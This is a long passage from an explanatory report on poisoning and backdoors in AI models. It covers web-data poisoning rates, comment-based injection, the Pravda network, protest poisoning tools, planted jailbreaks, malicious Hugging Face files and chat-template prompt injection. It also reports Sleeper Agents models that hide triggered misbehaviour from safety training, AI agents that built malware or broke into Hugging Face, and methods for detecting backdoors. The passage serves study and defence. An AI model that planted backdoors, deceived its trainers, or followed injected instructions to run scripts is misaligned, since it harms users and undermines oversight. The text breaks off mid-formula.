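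The researchers also looked for signs that someone had already exploited the first weakness. An attack would leave a domain with a new owner and different pictures. In Conceptual Captions 3M, where they had the original pictures for comparison, one domain matched this pattern, but its new owner was a speculator who showed advertisements. They found no case in LAION-400M, but that search was less thorough. About 180 million pictures had changed since the dataset came out, and the researchers could inspect only a few thousand of the more than four million domains involved. There is therefore no public case of this attack up to August 2022, and the evidence that none occurred is good for Conceptual Captions 3M and modest for LAION-400M.

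Six of the ten datasets now include a cryptographic hash for each picture, a short code that changes if the file changes at all. Carlini and colleagues also added an option to check these hashes to the most popular download program, which accounted for about three quarters of the traffic they saw. The check rejects harmless changes along with hostile ones. Of the 3.3 million pictures in Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their hashes. Users who turn on the check lose most of the dataset, which may be why three datasets published after the first version of the paper had no hashes. The researchers also told Wikipedia about the timing problem and suggested copying articles in random order or holding each copy back until editors had reviewed it. Neither remedy helps much with Common Crawl, which has no trusted original to compare with and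 no editors.

### 250 documents

In the Berkeley group's 2006 calculation, the effort an attack required rose in proportion to the amount of honest data. Researchers who later studied language models usually assumed something similar, that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that is 260 million tokens, about as much text as 2,000 novels.

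Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models from scratch in four sizes, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The documents were meant to teach the models a harmless backdoor that made them produce gibberish when a certain phrase appeared.

They measured gibberish by its perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict:

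perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(tokenᵢ) )

Here n is the number of tokens, and p(tokenᵢ) is the probability of each token given the ones before it. Text with a perplexity of 20 is about as hard to guess, token by token, as the roll of a 20-sided die. Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the phrase. With 250 documents, it rose by more than 200 in models of every size.

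| Model size (parameters) | Training text (tokens) | Share taken up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet both learned the behaviour after about the same number of poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they taught a partly trained model to switch from English to German, and again in fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In the fine-tuning experiments, they taught models to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and a hundredfold increase in clean examples made little difference.

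The constant number of poisoned documents applies to one very simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues say that more complex ones might need more data. They didn't test whether the gibberish backdoor survives the fine-tuning that every commercial chatbot goes through, so they write that they have not shown a complete attack. In the German experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Their largest model was also small by commercial standards, so applying the constant number to larger models is an extrapolation.

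In its own account of the study, Anthropic adds that the attacker's main problem is guaranteeing that a page will enter the training data, not the number of documents needed. An attacker who could guarantee this for a single page could simply make the page longer.

### Getting in, and staying in

Later research has examined both halves of that problem. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, considered an attacker who owns no websites and posts comments on other people's. They broke the chance of success into steps:

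P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

About 3.4% of the Common Crawl pages that Graf and colleagues scanned had comments. When they replaced existing comments with their own text in a simulation, 71.9% of the replacements survived extraction, and 5.5% of those pages then passed the filters used for an open language model. The product of these three rates is 0.13%, so by this estimate an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 into the data. Graf and colleagues consider that within the reach of automated commenting.

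This estimate is probably too favourable to the attacker. The researchers posted nothing on real websites, so it doesn't account for spam protection or moderators. The figure of 250 also comes from an experiment by Souly and colleagues in which the documents averaged 1,680 tokens. The planted comments averaged only 37.5 words, and nobody has shown that 250 of them would have the same effect.

Graf and colleagues trained small models on data that included text favouring one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. With 0.1% of the training text poisoned, the models chose the favoured company about 20 percentage points more often than clean models did. Ordinary fine-tuning removed much of this difference, especially in larger models. It left 7.4 points in the smallest model, which had 65 million parameters, and 2.6 points in the largest, which had 1.3 billion.

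Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite trend for a more dangerous behaviour. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters to work as agents that type commands into a computer. By poisoning only the first stage of training, they planted a backdoor that made the agent download and run a stranger's program. When the trigger was a kind of file path that could turn up in a user's own request, the largest agent ran the program at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test tasks, compared with 13.1% for the smallest. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, the figure for the largest agent was only 10.5%.

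These results don't necessarily contradict each other. Graf and colleagues measured a general leaning, which ordinary fine-tuning can dilute with thousands of even-handed answers. If a trigger never appears in the clean examples, fine-tuning on them doesn't teach the model to respond to it differently. The two teams also used different measures. Counting one success in 32 attempts as a successful attack is a generous standard, though a reasonable one for an agent that people use all day.

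The amount of poison matters more. In Hu and colleagues' main experiments, poison made up 0.1% of the text, or about 100 million tokens in 500,000 documents. With only 2,500 poisoned documents, the rare trigger worked on 1.4% of tasks, compared with 20% for the full amount in the same series of runs. Those 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 tokens in the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used. An amount of text that reliably made models produce gibberish was therefore almost useless for planting a harmful command that had to survive later training. The 1.4% comes from a single run, so it is only a rough estimate.

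*Homeopathic Learning* (2026), a study of fine-tuning, complicates the idea that only the number of poisoned examples matters. It tested whether models learned to answer "Michael" in German. With 100,000 clean examples, one model learned this from 500 poisoned examples but not from 400. With 1,500 poisoned examples, the peak success rate stayed between 42% and 62% as the researchers added up to 400,000 clean ones, which fits the idea that a constant number is enough. But another model didn't learn the behaviour from 15,000 poisoned examples alone, even after longer training. Clean data can evidently help a model learn when to show the behaviour, so adding more of it isn't a dependable defence.

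### The Pravda network

All of these results are demonstrations. The best-known claim of a hostile attack on web data concerns the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian propaganda. According to Ridl, a website on Russian politics, the American Sunlight Project reported in February 2025 that the sites published about three million articles a year and had almost no readers. The project, which studies disinformation, concluded that the articles were meant for AI systems and called the practice "LLM grooming".

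The next month the rating company NewsGuard published an audit of ten chatbots. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reported that the chatbots repeated the network's false stories 33% of the time. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* adds that they debunked the stories in 48.2% of answers and were inconclusive in 18.2%. As evidence of intent, Sadeghi and Blachez quote John Mark Dougan, an American they describe as a Moscow-based propagandist, who told a conference there that "we can actually change worldwide AI". His remark shows that people in Moscow were discussing the idea, but it doesn't show who runs the network.

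Academic researchers repeated the exercise on 22 April 2025 and got much lower figures. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* reports that they put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, asking each question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim. Gemini had the highest rate, at 13.5%. The choice of questions matters, because asking only easy ones could also produce a figure as low as 5%. The researchers recorded which kinds of question led the chatbots to cite Pravda sites.

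| Kind of question | Questions | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taken from NewsGuard's audit | 5 | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Obscure claims matching Pravda articles | 5 | 160 | 20 (12.5%) |
| Well-known claims that major media had debunked | 3 | 96 | 0 |

The researchers blame "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. A chatbot that searches for an obscure story about a laboratory in Armenia may find only the Pravda article. But only four of the 34 answers that cited a Pravda site used it to support a false claim.

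The academics criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions, for choosing obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and for counting answers that flagged a claim as false as if they had repeated it. The first objection is serious, because nobody can rerun the audit exactly. The last is harder to reconcile with the published breakdown, which has a separate category for debunking. Some of the gap between 33% and 5% may also come from the choice of chatbots (NewsGuard tested ten and the academics four) and from changes the companies made after the bad publicity in March.

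Data voids and deliberate manipulation are largely compatible explanations. A propagandist who publishes millions of articles will fill many data voids, whether or not he means to, and the researchers note that people can create such voids on purpose. Their results show that an ordinary user is unlikely to encounter this material, but they provide little evidence about what the network's owners intended.

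The audit also does not show that any model learned the false claims in training. All four chatbots could search the web, and a chatbot that links to a Pravda page has usually just found that page in a search. Sadeghi and Blachez also refer to the chatbots' "retrieved data", but they go on to say that the network distorts how language models process news. Many people understood the audit as evidence of poisoned training.

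In *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, and the Finnish company CheckFirst reported finding links to the network in Wikipedia's sources, in notes that X users add to posts, and in chatbot answers. Evidence about training data came later and is thinner. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reported finding the network's articles in Common Crawl, along with further signs that language models had absorbed them. Their presence in Common Crawl means that developers could have trained on them, but it doesn't show that the articles passed any company's filters or that training on them changed a model's answers.

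The publishing campaign and the chatbots' citations are confirmed, since several groups have documented both and the websites are public. The intended audience is inferred, but the inference is strong because few people would write articles without expecting them to be read or used. It remains unproven that the articles have poisoned any model's training.

### Learned in training or found by searching

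*The Pravda Network and its Impacts on Large Language Models*, a student research project at the University of Michigan, describes two ways a false claim can reach a chatbot's answer. The model may have learned the claim in training, or the chatbot may have searched the web and summarised a page containing it, which is called retrieval. The difference matters because a company can block a bad website from its search results in an afternoon, but removing something a model has learned may require retraining.

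Suppose a website publishes an invented story on 3 June that a minister secretly owns a villa in Nice, and a chatbot repeats it on 5 June. If the developer finished collecting training data in January, the chatbot must have found the story by searching. For a story published before data collection ended, a tester can switch off the search function and ask again, and if the claim disappears, it came from a search. With an open-weight model, the tester can run a copy on a computer with no internet connection, which is more reliable than switching off search on a website.

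Even if the claim survives, the model may have learned it from somewhere other than the website under suspicion, such as a newspaper article refuting it. The question may also have supplied the story, and many chatbots agree too readily with what a user seems to believe. A careful audit therefore includes control questions about stories that the tester made up. If, hypothetically, a chatbot confirmed 6% of the website's stories and 5% of the tester's, the website would probably have had little influence. Neither Pravda audit reported such a control.

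As with an author's book, only the developer of a commercial model could prove that the website influenced the model, by training a version without the website's pages. If an open model's training data is published, outsiders can at least check whether it includes the pages.

### Artists' tools and protest poisoning

Some people poison web data openly, as a protest. Nightshade, which researchers at the University of Chicago released in January 2024, changes a picture in ways that people barely notice but that mislead a model trained on it. An artist might use it to post a drawing of a dog that teaches the model something closer to a cat. Nightshade's sister program, Glaze, is instead meant to stop a model from imitating the artist's style.

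*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that users downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in its first five days. In its makers' experiments, fewer than 100 altered pictures corrupted how the image model Stable Diffusion XL depicted one subject. Later research found that protections like Nightshade weaken when developers adapt to them or simply enlarge the pictures before training. Nobody has published the number of altered pictures online, and the download count doesn't measure it.

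There is no public case of Nightshade harming a production model. Such damage could be hard to recognise, because a developer whose model drew odd dogs would probably discard that version and blame the training data in general. Developers also have little reason to announce that their critics have succeeded.

To find out who uses these tools, Zhang and colleagues collected 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities, up to June 2026, and identified 3,312 actions against AI that people discussed or reported. Only 4.6% of these actions involved data poisoning, but this understates the interest in poisoning because the researchers classed Nightshade with Glaze as "image cloaking". Most posts about cloaking, poisoning and similar tools only discussed them. In anti-AI communities, 30.7% of such posts recommended using the tools and 7.5% explained how.

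Other tools target the crawlers that collect text. A tarpit such as Nepenthes traps a crawler in endless generated pages, mainly to waste its time. Poison Fountain is closer to data poisoning. The service produces text and program code with deliberate mistakes, and its developer invites website owners to pass this material on to AI crawlers. Zhang and colleagues sampled 322 of its documents and found errors in 68%, including a baseball report with a team that doesn't exist. The movement around the service is smaller than its publicity suggests, since the developer wrote more than half of the posts in its Reddit community.

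Some of this material has reached public datasets. From January to June 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents from three addresses that Reddit users had disclosed.

| Source | Times captured | Distinct documents |
|---|---|---|
| Nepenthes maze | 511 | 495 |
| A blogger's home-made tarpit | 179 | 55 |
| Poison Fountain | 14 | 14 |

The makers of the tools ran all three addresses. Zhang and colleagues checked one independently run copy of Poison Fountain and did not find it in the archive. They found another 4,353 documents on two websites belonging to the developer of a third tool, the tarpit Iocaine.

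They also searched FineWeb, a published training dataset made from Common Crawl, and found one Nepenthes page among more than 443 million documents in the two crawls they scanned. FineWeb's data ended in June 2025, before Poison Fountain existed, so this search couldn't have found anything from that service. AI companies also run their own crawlers, and outsiders don't know what those have collected.

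Poison Fountain's 14 documents can't be usefully compared with the 250 in Souly and colleagues' experiment, because all 250 taught the same response to the same phrase. Poison Fountain's mistakes are all different, and a model that reads one false baseball report will usually have read thousands of true ones. Protesters would presumably need far more text to make a model worse in general, but nobody has measured how much.

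Filters may not keep poisoned data out of training datasets. Zhang and colleagues ran Poison Fountain's program code through the public filters for one code dataset, and 93.6% passed, compared with 95.0% of real code. These filters check whether code is well formed, not whether it works. For ordinary text, between 0.1% and 50.8% passed, depending on the filter, and the filters removed text based on its layout rather than its errors. Six language models used to detect the errors agreed poorly with human checkers. The result for code matters only if somebody uploads the faulty code to the public repositories that supply such datasets. One protest tool already automates these uploads.

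Zhang and colleagues trained no models on what they collected, and there is no public case of protest poisoning measurably harming a production model. The attempts are confirmed, since the developers announce them and anyone can inspect the pages. Whether they count as hostile depends partly on perspective. An artist who alters her own drawings and posts them on her own website intends to damage models, but she can damage only those whose developers take the drawings.

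### Planted jailbreaks

A jailbreak is text that gets a model to ignore its restrictions. Jailbreakers post their work online, web crawlers collect it, and some people say that it has affected later models. The two best-known reports, both from 2025, trace back to a jailbreaker who posts as Pliny the Liberator. According to the first, instructions hidden in code comments on the code-sharing website GitHub ended up in DeepSeek's R1 and affected its answers months later. According to the second, a short command containing Pliny's name was enough to make xAI's Grok 4 drop its restrictions, supposedly because the model had learned from the many jailbreaks posted on X.

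Both stories are plausible, because code and social media posts may receive little filtering. But a working jailbreak isn't evidence that the model was trained on it, because people write jailbreaks to work on models that weren't. Both companies' chatbots could also search the web, and Grok could search X, so they may have retrieved the text rather than learned it in training. A model trained on news coverage of Pliny might also recognise his name and play along without having learned any particular jailbreak.

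The claim about R1 would be easier to check, since R1 is open-weight and anyone can run it offline. A convincing test would show that the planted text triggers the behaviour in R1, that similar text that was never posted does not, and that the planted text has no such effect on a comparable model whose training data predates the planting. Without such a comparison, both reports are single-source incidents at best. The unusual answers may well have occurred, but it is a guess that training caused them.

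## Malicious and backdoored models on public repositories

Most people who want an open-weight model get it from Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish one. It had about 750,000 models in July 2024 (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024, *Models Are Codes*) and more than 3.2 million public models by November 2026.

A downloaded model can harm its user in two ways. The file may contain ordinary malicious code that runs when a program opens it, and this code can steal passwords even if the file contains no working model. Or the file may contain no malicious code, but the model's parameters may hold a backdoor that changes the model's answers when a trigger appears.

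The research forecasts were mainly about backdoors in a model's parameters, like the one in ENISA's surveillance camera example. Security companies also use "backdoor" for any program that lets an intruder into a computer. JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* is about malicious code, and the models it describes had no hidden change in their answers. Readers could mistake such reports for evidence that the forecasts came true years ago.

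### Why opening a file can run a program

A file that holds only a model's parameters, which are numbers, is fairly safe to open. But many developers save models with pickle, a standard tool of the Python programming language. A pickle file holds a list of steps for rebuilding an object, and those steps can include running other code. This is convenient for researchers whose models have unusual parts, but it also means that opening a stranger's pickle file can run any code the stranger put in it.

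Zhao and colleagues compared 15 file formats. They rated five pickle-like formats as fully open to malicious code and four others, from Google's TensorFlow and the related Keras software, as partly open. They considered the other six safe, including Safetensors, which Hugging Face developed to store numbers but no executable code. In July 2024, more than 55% of the models on Hugging Face still used pickle or a format based on it.

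### Researchers' tests among the finds

In early 2024 the security company JFrog reported about 100 models on Hugging Face with harmful payloads. One of them gave a remote server control of any computer that opened it. The server's address belonged to a South Korean research network, and a nearly identical model carried a warning not to download it. JFrog let a decoy computer with fake secrets connect to the attacker's server, but it received no commands during the day it was connected.

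JFrog concluded that the authors might be researchers, though it criticised them for publishing working attack code. It also wrote that most "malicious" payloads on the site were attempts by researchers or bug hunters to show that code could run. It later said by email that only ten of the 100 were "truly malicious", according to *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices*, an Ars Technica article reposted by TNN Support. JFrog took users' complaints about one model as a sign that those users were victims, but a user can report a dangerous file without having opened it.

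Zhao and colleagues ran their own scanner for three months on a copy of Hugging Face at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. They found malicious code in 91 of 705,991 models. After reading the code, they judged some of these to be researchers' experiments. Ten came from one of the accounts JFrog had noticed, which had labelled its models "for research use". Their clearest criminal find was a script accompanying a dataset that stole passwords from the Chrome browser and sent them to a remote server.

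In January 2025 ReversingLabs found two more models on Hugging Face that connected to a remote server. The site's scanner had not flagged them, probably because they were compressed in an unusual way. The compression also stopped PyTorch, the software they were made for, from opening them normally, so an ordinary user would have got an error message and not been infected. ReversingLabs thought the models looked like a proof of concept. One was called "ballr7", and JFrog's finds included a model called "baller13" and a user called "baller423", so the same people may have been testing the site for a year. Hugging Face removed the two models within 24 hours and improved its scanner.

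Outsiders could inspect all these files, so they certainly existed and contained harmful code. Whether the people who made them meant to harm anyone is much less certain, and none of the three investigations identified a person or company whose computer an attacker had used.

### False alarms

Hugging Face and Microsoft built a scanner that checks pickle files for functions that attackers often use. JFrog (2025) examined every model the scanner had marked "unsafe" and found that more than 96% were false alarms. Some of the rest were presumably researchers' tests. Scanners had marked another 28,000 models as "suspicious", including a legitimate one with 3 million downloads a month.

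JFrog had a commercial reason to criticize existing scanners because it was announcing its own, but Zhao and colleagues had independently seen the same problem. The function behind many of the false alarms appeared 3,775 times in the models they scanned, and they found no malicious use of it. Hugging Face also says, on its page about JFrog's scanner, that code inside model weights is not always malicious.

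Scanners also missed real problems, though one of JFrog's examples is odd. JFrog attributes "clear malicious intent" to a model that opens the Windows calculator, a harmless action researchers often use to show that code can run. The model came from the account MustEr, which JFrog had identified a year earlier as belonging to its own research team. Zhao and colleagues also used a model from this account to illustrate how they analyse a malicious file.

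Counts of malicious models vary widely by source. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites another count, by JFrog, and *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports the largest scan so far.

| Source of the count | Models examined | Reported as malicious | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| JFrog, early 2024 | Not given | About 100 | Unknown |
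| Zhao and colleagues, mid-2024 | 705,991 | 91 | 1 in 7,800 |
| JFrog, cited by Trend Micro | More than 1 million | 400 | About 1 in 2,500 |
| Düzgün, November 2026 | 3,273,389 | 5 | 1 in 655,000 |

Düzgün's five finds in the last row were all in one format, GGUF. He ran his scan on a single day, so he missed everything that Hugging Face had already removed. The lower count therefore doesn't mean that the site became almost a hundred times safer.

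### The attacks of 2026

On 7 May 2026, the AI security company HiddenLayer found a Hugging Face repository that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter release and copied its description almost word for word. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) reports that the repository included a script that downloaded a password-stealing program for Windows. The repository had reached Hugging Face's list of top trending models, with 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thought the attackers had "almost certainly artificially inflated" the figures, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI*. The attack is confirmed, because the files were public and Hugging Face removed them, but the download count is very weak evidence of how many people lost passwords.

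In October, *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму* (Antipov, 2026) reported on fake copies of Alibaba's Qwen2 that mined cryptocurrency on victims' computers. One of the most popular fakes contained no neural network.

The next month JFrog found a campaign that an AI agent had apparently built, uploaded and tested. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a fake Llama model that stole passwords and access keys from the servers that loaded it. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tried the model on its own machine and published its own keys. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day. The locations meant to receive the stolen data were empty, so there is no known victim, and nobody has identified the person directing the agent.

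Since version 2.6, PyTorch has by default blocked code in pickle files from running, which would have stopped the copies of this campaign's malicious program hidden there. The agent had also put the program in separate Python files, which run only if the user gives permission. A second fake from the same account had no parameters and no pickle file, and Hugging Face gave no warning about it. Safer formats have largely prevented attacks that infect a computer when someone merely opens a model, so attackers now have to get someone to run a program, as with other malware.

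The five models in Düzgün's scan used the chat template for their attacks. This is short text with simple logic, stored with a model, that arranges the user's message in the form the model expects. An altered template can add instructions that the user never sees. Two of the models also contained a Windows remote-control program, hidden in an unused part of the file. On 26 November, their author changed the templates so that every answer began with a command to start the program. In the other three, a common phrase in the user's message triggered an instruction for AI agents to download and run a script.

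The hidden behaviour of those three models was close to a backdoor because it needed a trigger. But it was in the template, which anyone can read, and replacing the template removes it. The parameters were unaltered. The attack was prompt injection packaged with the model. Zhao and colleagues rated GGUF "safe" in 2024, but their rating was about whether opening a file can run code. Opening these files ran no code, but the model's output could still persuade a person or an agent to run some.

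Düzgün refers to more than 2,400 victims in his title, but says in the text that this is the number of downloads, not people. The two models with the hidden program account for 1,946 of the 2,428 downloads, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). Copies downloaded before 26 November contained the program but not the command that starts it. The download count is from 27 November, so most of these copies were probably harmless unless their owners downloaded the models again.

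The attempts are well confirmed. In *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, Cornelißen (2026) found through his own check that Hugging Face had disabled all five by 29 November. He also found a copy of one file on Ollama, another source of models, with 173 downloads and a digital fingerprint that matched Düzgün's. Neither Cornelißen nor Düzgün reported an infected computer.

An attacker could do more damage by replacing a well-known model than by uploading an unknown one. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's production systems, where it might have been able to replace a well-known model. Underhill (2026) reports in *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* that Hugging Face found no evidence of the agent modifying any public models.

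### Backdoors in the parameters

A backdoored model f′ has to meet two conditions, where f is the sound model, x any normal input, t the trigger and y* the answer the attacker wants:

f′(x) ≈ f(x)  and  f′(x with t) = y*

Ordinary testing checks only the first condition.

Geigel had hidden a backdoor in a neural network by 2013, according to *You Are the Trigger* (2026). Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg made the idea well known in 2017 with *BadNets*. They trained a model to recognise American traffic signs, but to mistake stop signs with a small sticker on them for speed limit signs. It made this mistake more than 90% of the time, and recognised signs without stickers about as well as a model without the backdoor.

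The researchers then retrained the model to recognise Swedish signs, as a customer might after downloading it. The backdoor partly survived, and the sticker reduced the new model's accuracy by about 25%. Nobody was exposed, because the models stayed in the laboratory. The researchers also found that one file in a public collection of models didn't match its published fingerprint. The mismatch was probably innocent, but none of the users who had commented on the file had mentioned it, which suggests that few people were checking.

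In July 2023 the French company Mithril Security tested whether a tampered model could reach the public. In a demonstration called PoisonGPT, it edited one fact in GPT-J, an open language model from EleutherAI, so that the model named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. The edited model scored almost the same as the original on a standard test. Mithril uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", which leaves out the "h" in EleutherAI.

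Anyone who overlooked the missing letter could have downloaded the model, so the demonstration exposed real people to a falsehood, though a fairly harmless one. The falsehood needed no secret trigger, since any ordinary question about the moon landing could reveal it. Mithril did not report testing whether the falsehood survived further training. The company was also developing a product for proving where a model came from.

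*Sleeper Agents*, a January 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere, examined the effect of further training on backdoored models. The researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. They trained other models to repeat a hostile sentence when the prompt contained a tag indicating real use. They then applied the usual safety training methods, including training on good examples, rewarding good answers, and searching for prompts that produced the bad behaviour in order to train it away.

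The backdoors survived, and were most persistent in the largest models and in those the researchers had trained to reason about deceiving their trainers. The search for bad prompts even made the models recognise the true trigger more precisely, so the behaviour was better hidden. These models existed only in the laboratory, but the result means that anyone who adapts a downloaded model can't rely on further training to remove a backdoor, even if it sometimes does.

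### Has anyone found one?

There is no public case of a backdoor in the parameters of a published model that its makers had not announced. The large scans searched for malicious code, so they would all have missed a backdoor in the parameters of a model with no code in its file. Reports that jailbreaks planted on the web affected DeepSeek's R1 and xAI's Grok 4 do not establish such a case, since nobody has shown that training caused the behaviour.

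The case that people cite most often is a finding about R1 that the American security company CrowdStrike published in November 2025.

### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive words

CrowdStrike asked R1 and several other language models to write code, and compared the results when it added details such as the customer's location. TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago* reports that the test used 50 programming tasks and 121 combinations of added words. CrowdStrike ran each prompt five times, producing 30,250 answers per model, and scored each answer from 1 (secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) explains that the additions included both neutral context and subjects that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive, so CrowdStrike could distinguish the effect of politics from that of a longer prompt.

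HEAL Security reports that DeepSeek's R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt contained no trigger words. This rose to 27.2% when the prompt described an industrial control system based in Tibet. References to the Uyghurs and to Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made the code worse. In one example in CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, R1 put secret values directly into the code of a payment program and produced invalid code, but wrote that it followed "PayPal's best practices".

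News reports often describe the increase as 50%. The rise from 19% to 27.2% is 8.2 percentage points, or 43% of the starting rate. It is also less certain than the total of 30,250 suggests, because each combination of words had only 50 × 5 = 250 answers. The Tibet figure corresponds to 68 flawed answers out of 250, where about 48 would have been normal. If both rates come from 250 answers, the standard error of the difference, which measures how far luck typically moves it, is

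√(0.19 × 0.81/250 + 0.272 × 0.728/250) ≈ 3.8 points

The observed difference is about 2.2 times this. That would be fairly good evidence from a single comparison, but among around 120 combinations, luck alone would produce one or two increases of that size. Answers to the same task also tend to share the same faults, so 250 of them are weaker evidence than 250 independent answers. Luck is less likely to explain the whole pattern, because several sensitive subjects shifted the results in the same direction. The effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

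The effect could be real without being deliberate. Cybersecurity Help's *DeepSeek-R1 produces flawed code* quotes CrowdStrike as writing that it "seems unlikely" that DeepSeek trained the model to produce insecure code. CrowdStrike suggested emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave a certain way in one area has unintended effects in others. Chinese regulations require AI systems to avoid certain political content. If DeepSeek trained R1 to respond negatively to words such as "Uyghur", some of that negativity may have carried over into the code it writes.

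There is independent reason to think such training took place. CrowdStrike found that R1 refused almost half of the requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after planning a complete answer in its reasoning. CrowdStrike ran the open-weight model itself, so a filter on DeepSeek's website can't explain the refusals. An even simpler possibility is that R1 learned from web pages where these subjects appeared alongside poor code, though nobody has shown this.

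The behaviour would also be unusually inconsistent for a backdoor. R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases without any trigger, and its code was not vulnerable in more than 70% of cases with the Tibet trigger. According to SecurityBrief UK, CrowdStrike cautioned that the effect is an average over many answers. The models in *Sleeper Agents* responded to their triggers much more consistently. A saboteur might prefer a small effect because it is easier to deny, but there is no evidence of sabotage, and nobody has reported an attacker exploiting a vulnerability that R1 introduced this way.

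Researchers could narrow down the cause by giving CrowdStrike's prompts to a version of R1 published by the American company Perplexity, which trained it further to remove the political censorship. If the effect disappeared, the political training would be the likely cause, although further training can also weaken a planted backdoor. A conclusive test would require DeepSeek to retrain R1 without the political material. Until then, CrowdStrike's finding is evidence of a security problem but not of a hostile act.

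### How well a search would work

The most direct way to find a backdoor is to try every possible trigger, but there are far too many to test. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10¹⁵ possible three-token triggers. Trying them all at a million tests a second would take more than 30 years, and the tester would still have to recognise the bad behaviour.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) describes a shortcut for finding backdoors in language models. Models often memorise the examples that were used to plant a backdoor, so the scanner first has the model generate text freely, which may reproduce pieces of those examples. It then collects strings that recur, adds each one to normal prompts, and looks for signs of a trigger in the model's output and in its attention, the mechanism that controls how much each token influences the others.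 The user doesn't need to know the trigger or the hidden behaviour beforehand, or to retrain anything. The scanner needs the model's parameters, so outsiders can use it only on open-weight models.

Microsoft's method for recovering backdoor triggers worked well on test models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that it recovered a working trigger for most but not all of six models with a backdoor for writing insecure code. The paper also notes that the method is mainly suited to fixed triggers and gives no guarantee. Microsoft's test models had at most 14 billion parameters, while DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion.

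*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) later tested the scanner's starting assumption on a harder case, a model whose hidden behaviour appeared when a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. The model generated 512 short texts, and only one was related to the backdoor. The researchers' own scoring method ranked that text second, between two meaningless strings of numbers. They did not run Microsoft's complete scanner, and generating a few thousand texts would almost certainly have produced more related ones. But someone who didn't already suspect Harry Potter would have had little reason to pick out that one text.

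A mood is one of several triggers that are hard to search for. *You Are the Trigger* cites research in which the trigger was several short strings spread over a conversation, and other research in which a backdoor became active only when somebody fine-tuned the model. In 2022 Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor that no practical test of the model's answers will find.

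*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also set off the harmful behaviour in its test models. This makes a backdoor easier for defenders to find, and ordinary users might set it off by accident. In *Sleeper Agents*, however, training made the backdoored models respond to a narrower set of inputs, so an attacker may be able to prevent these unintended activations.

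Detecting a backdoor when it is triggered is also easier than finding it in advance. Researchers have trained simple classifiers, called probes, on a model's internal activity. On the *Sleeper Agents* models, probes distinguished answers in which the model was about to misbehave from normal ones with an AUC above 0.99, where 0.5 is chance. This did not require knowledge of the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports similarly good results in models of 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched languages on cue, but there the researchers knew the triggers. It also found that the internal features that detected the trigger were not necessarily the ones that controlled the behaviour. A probe can detect a backdoor only after someone has used the trigger, and an attacker who knows about the probe could train the model to evade it.

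How much the lack of finds should reassure anyone depends on how likely a search would have been to succeed. If q is the probability that a model had a backdoor before anyone looked, and d is the probability that the searches so far would have exposed it, then

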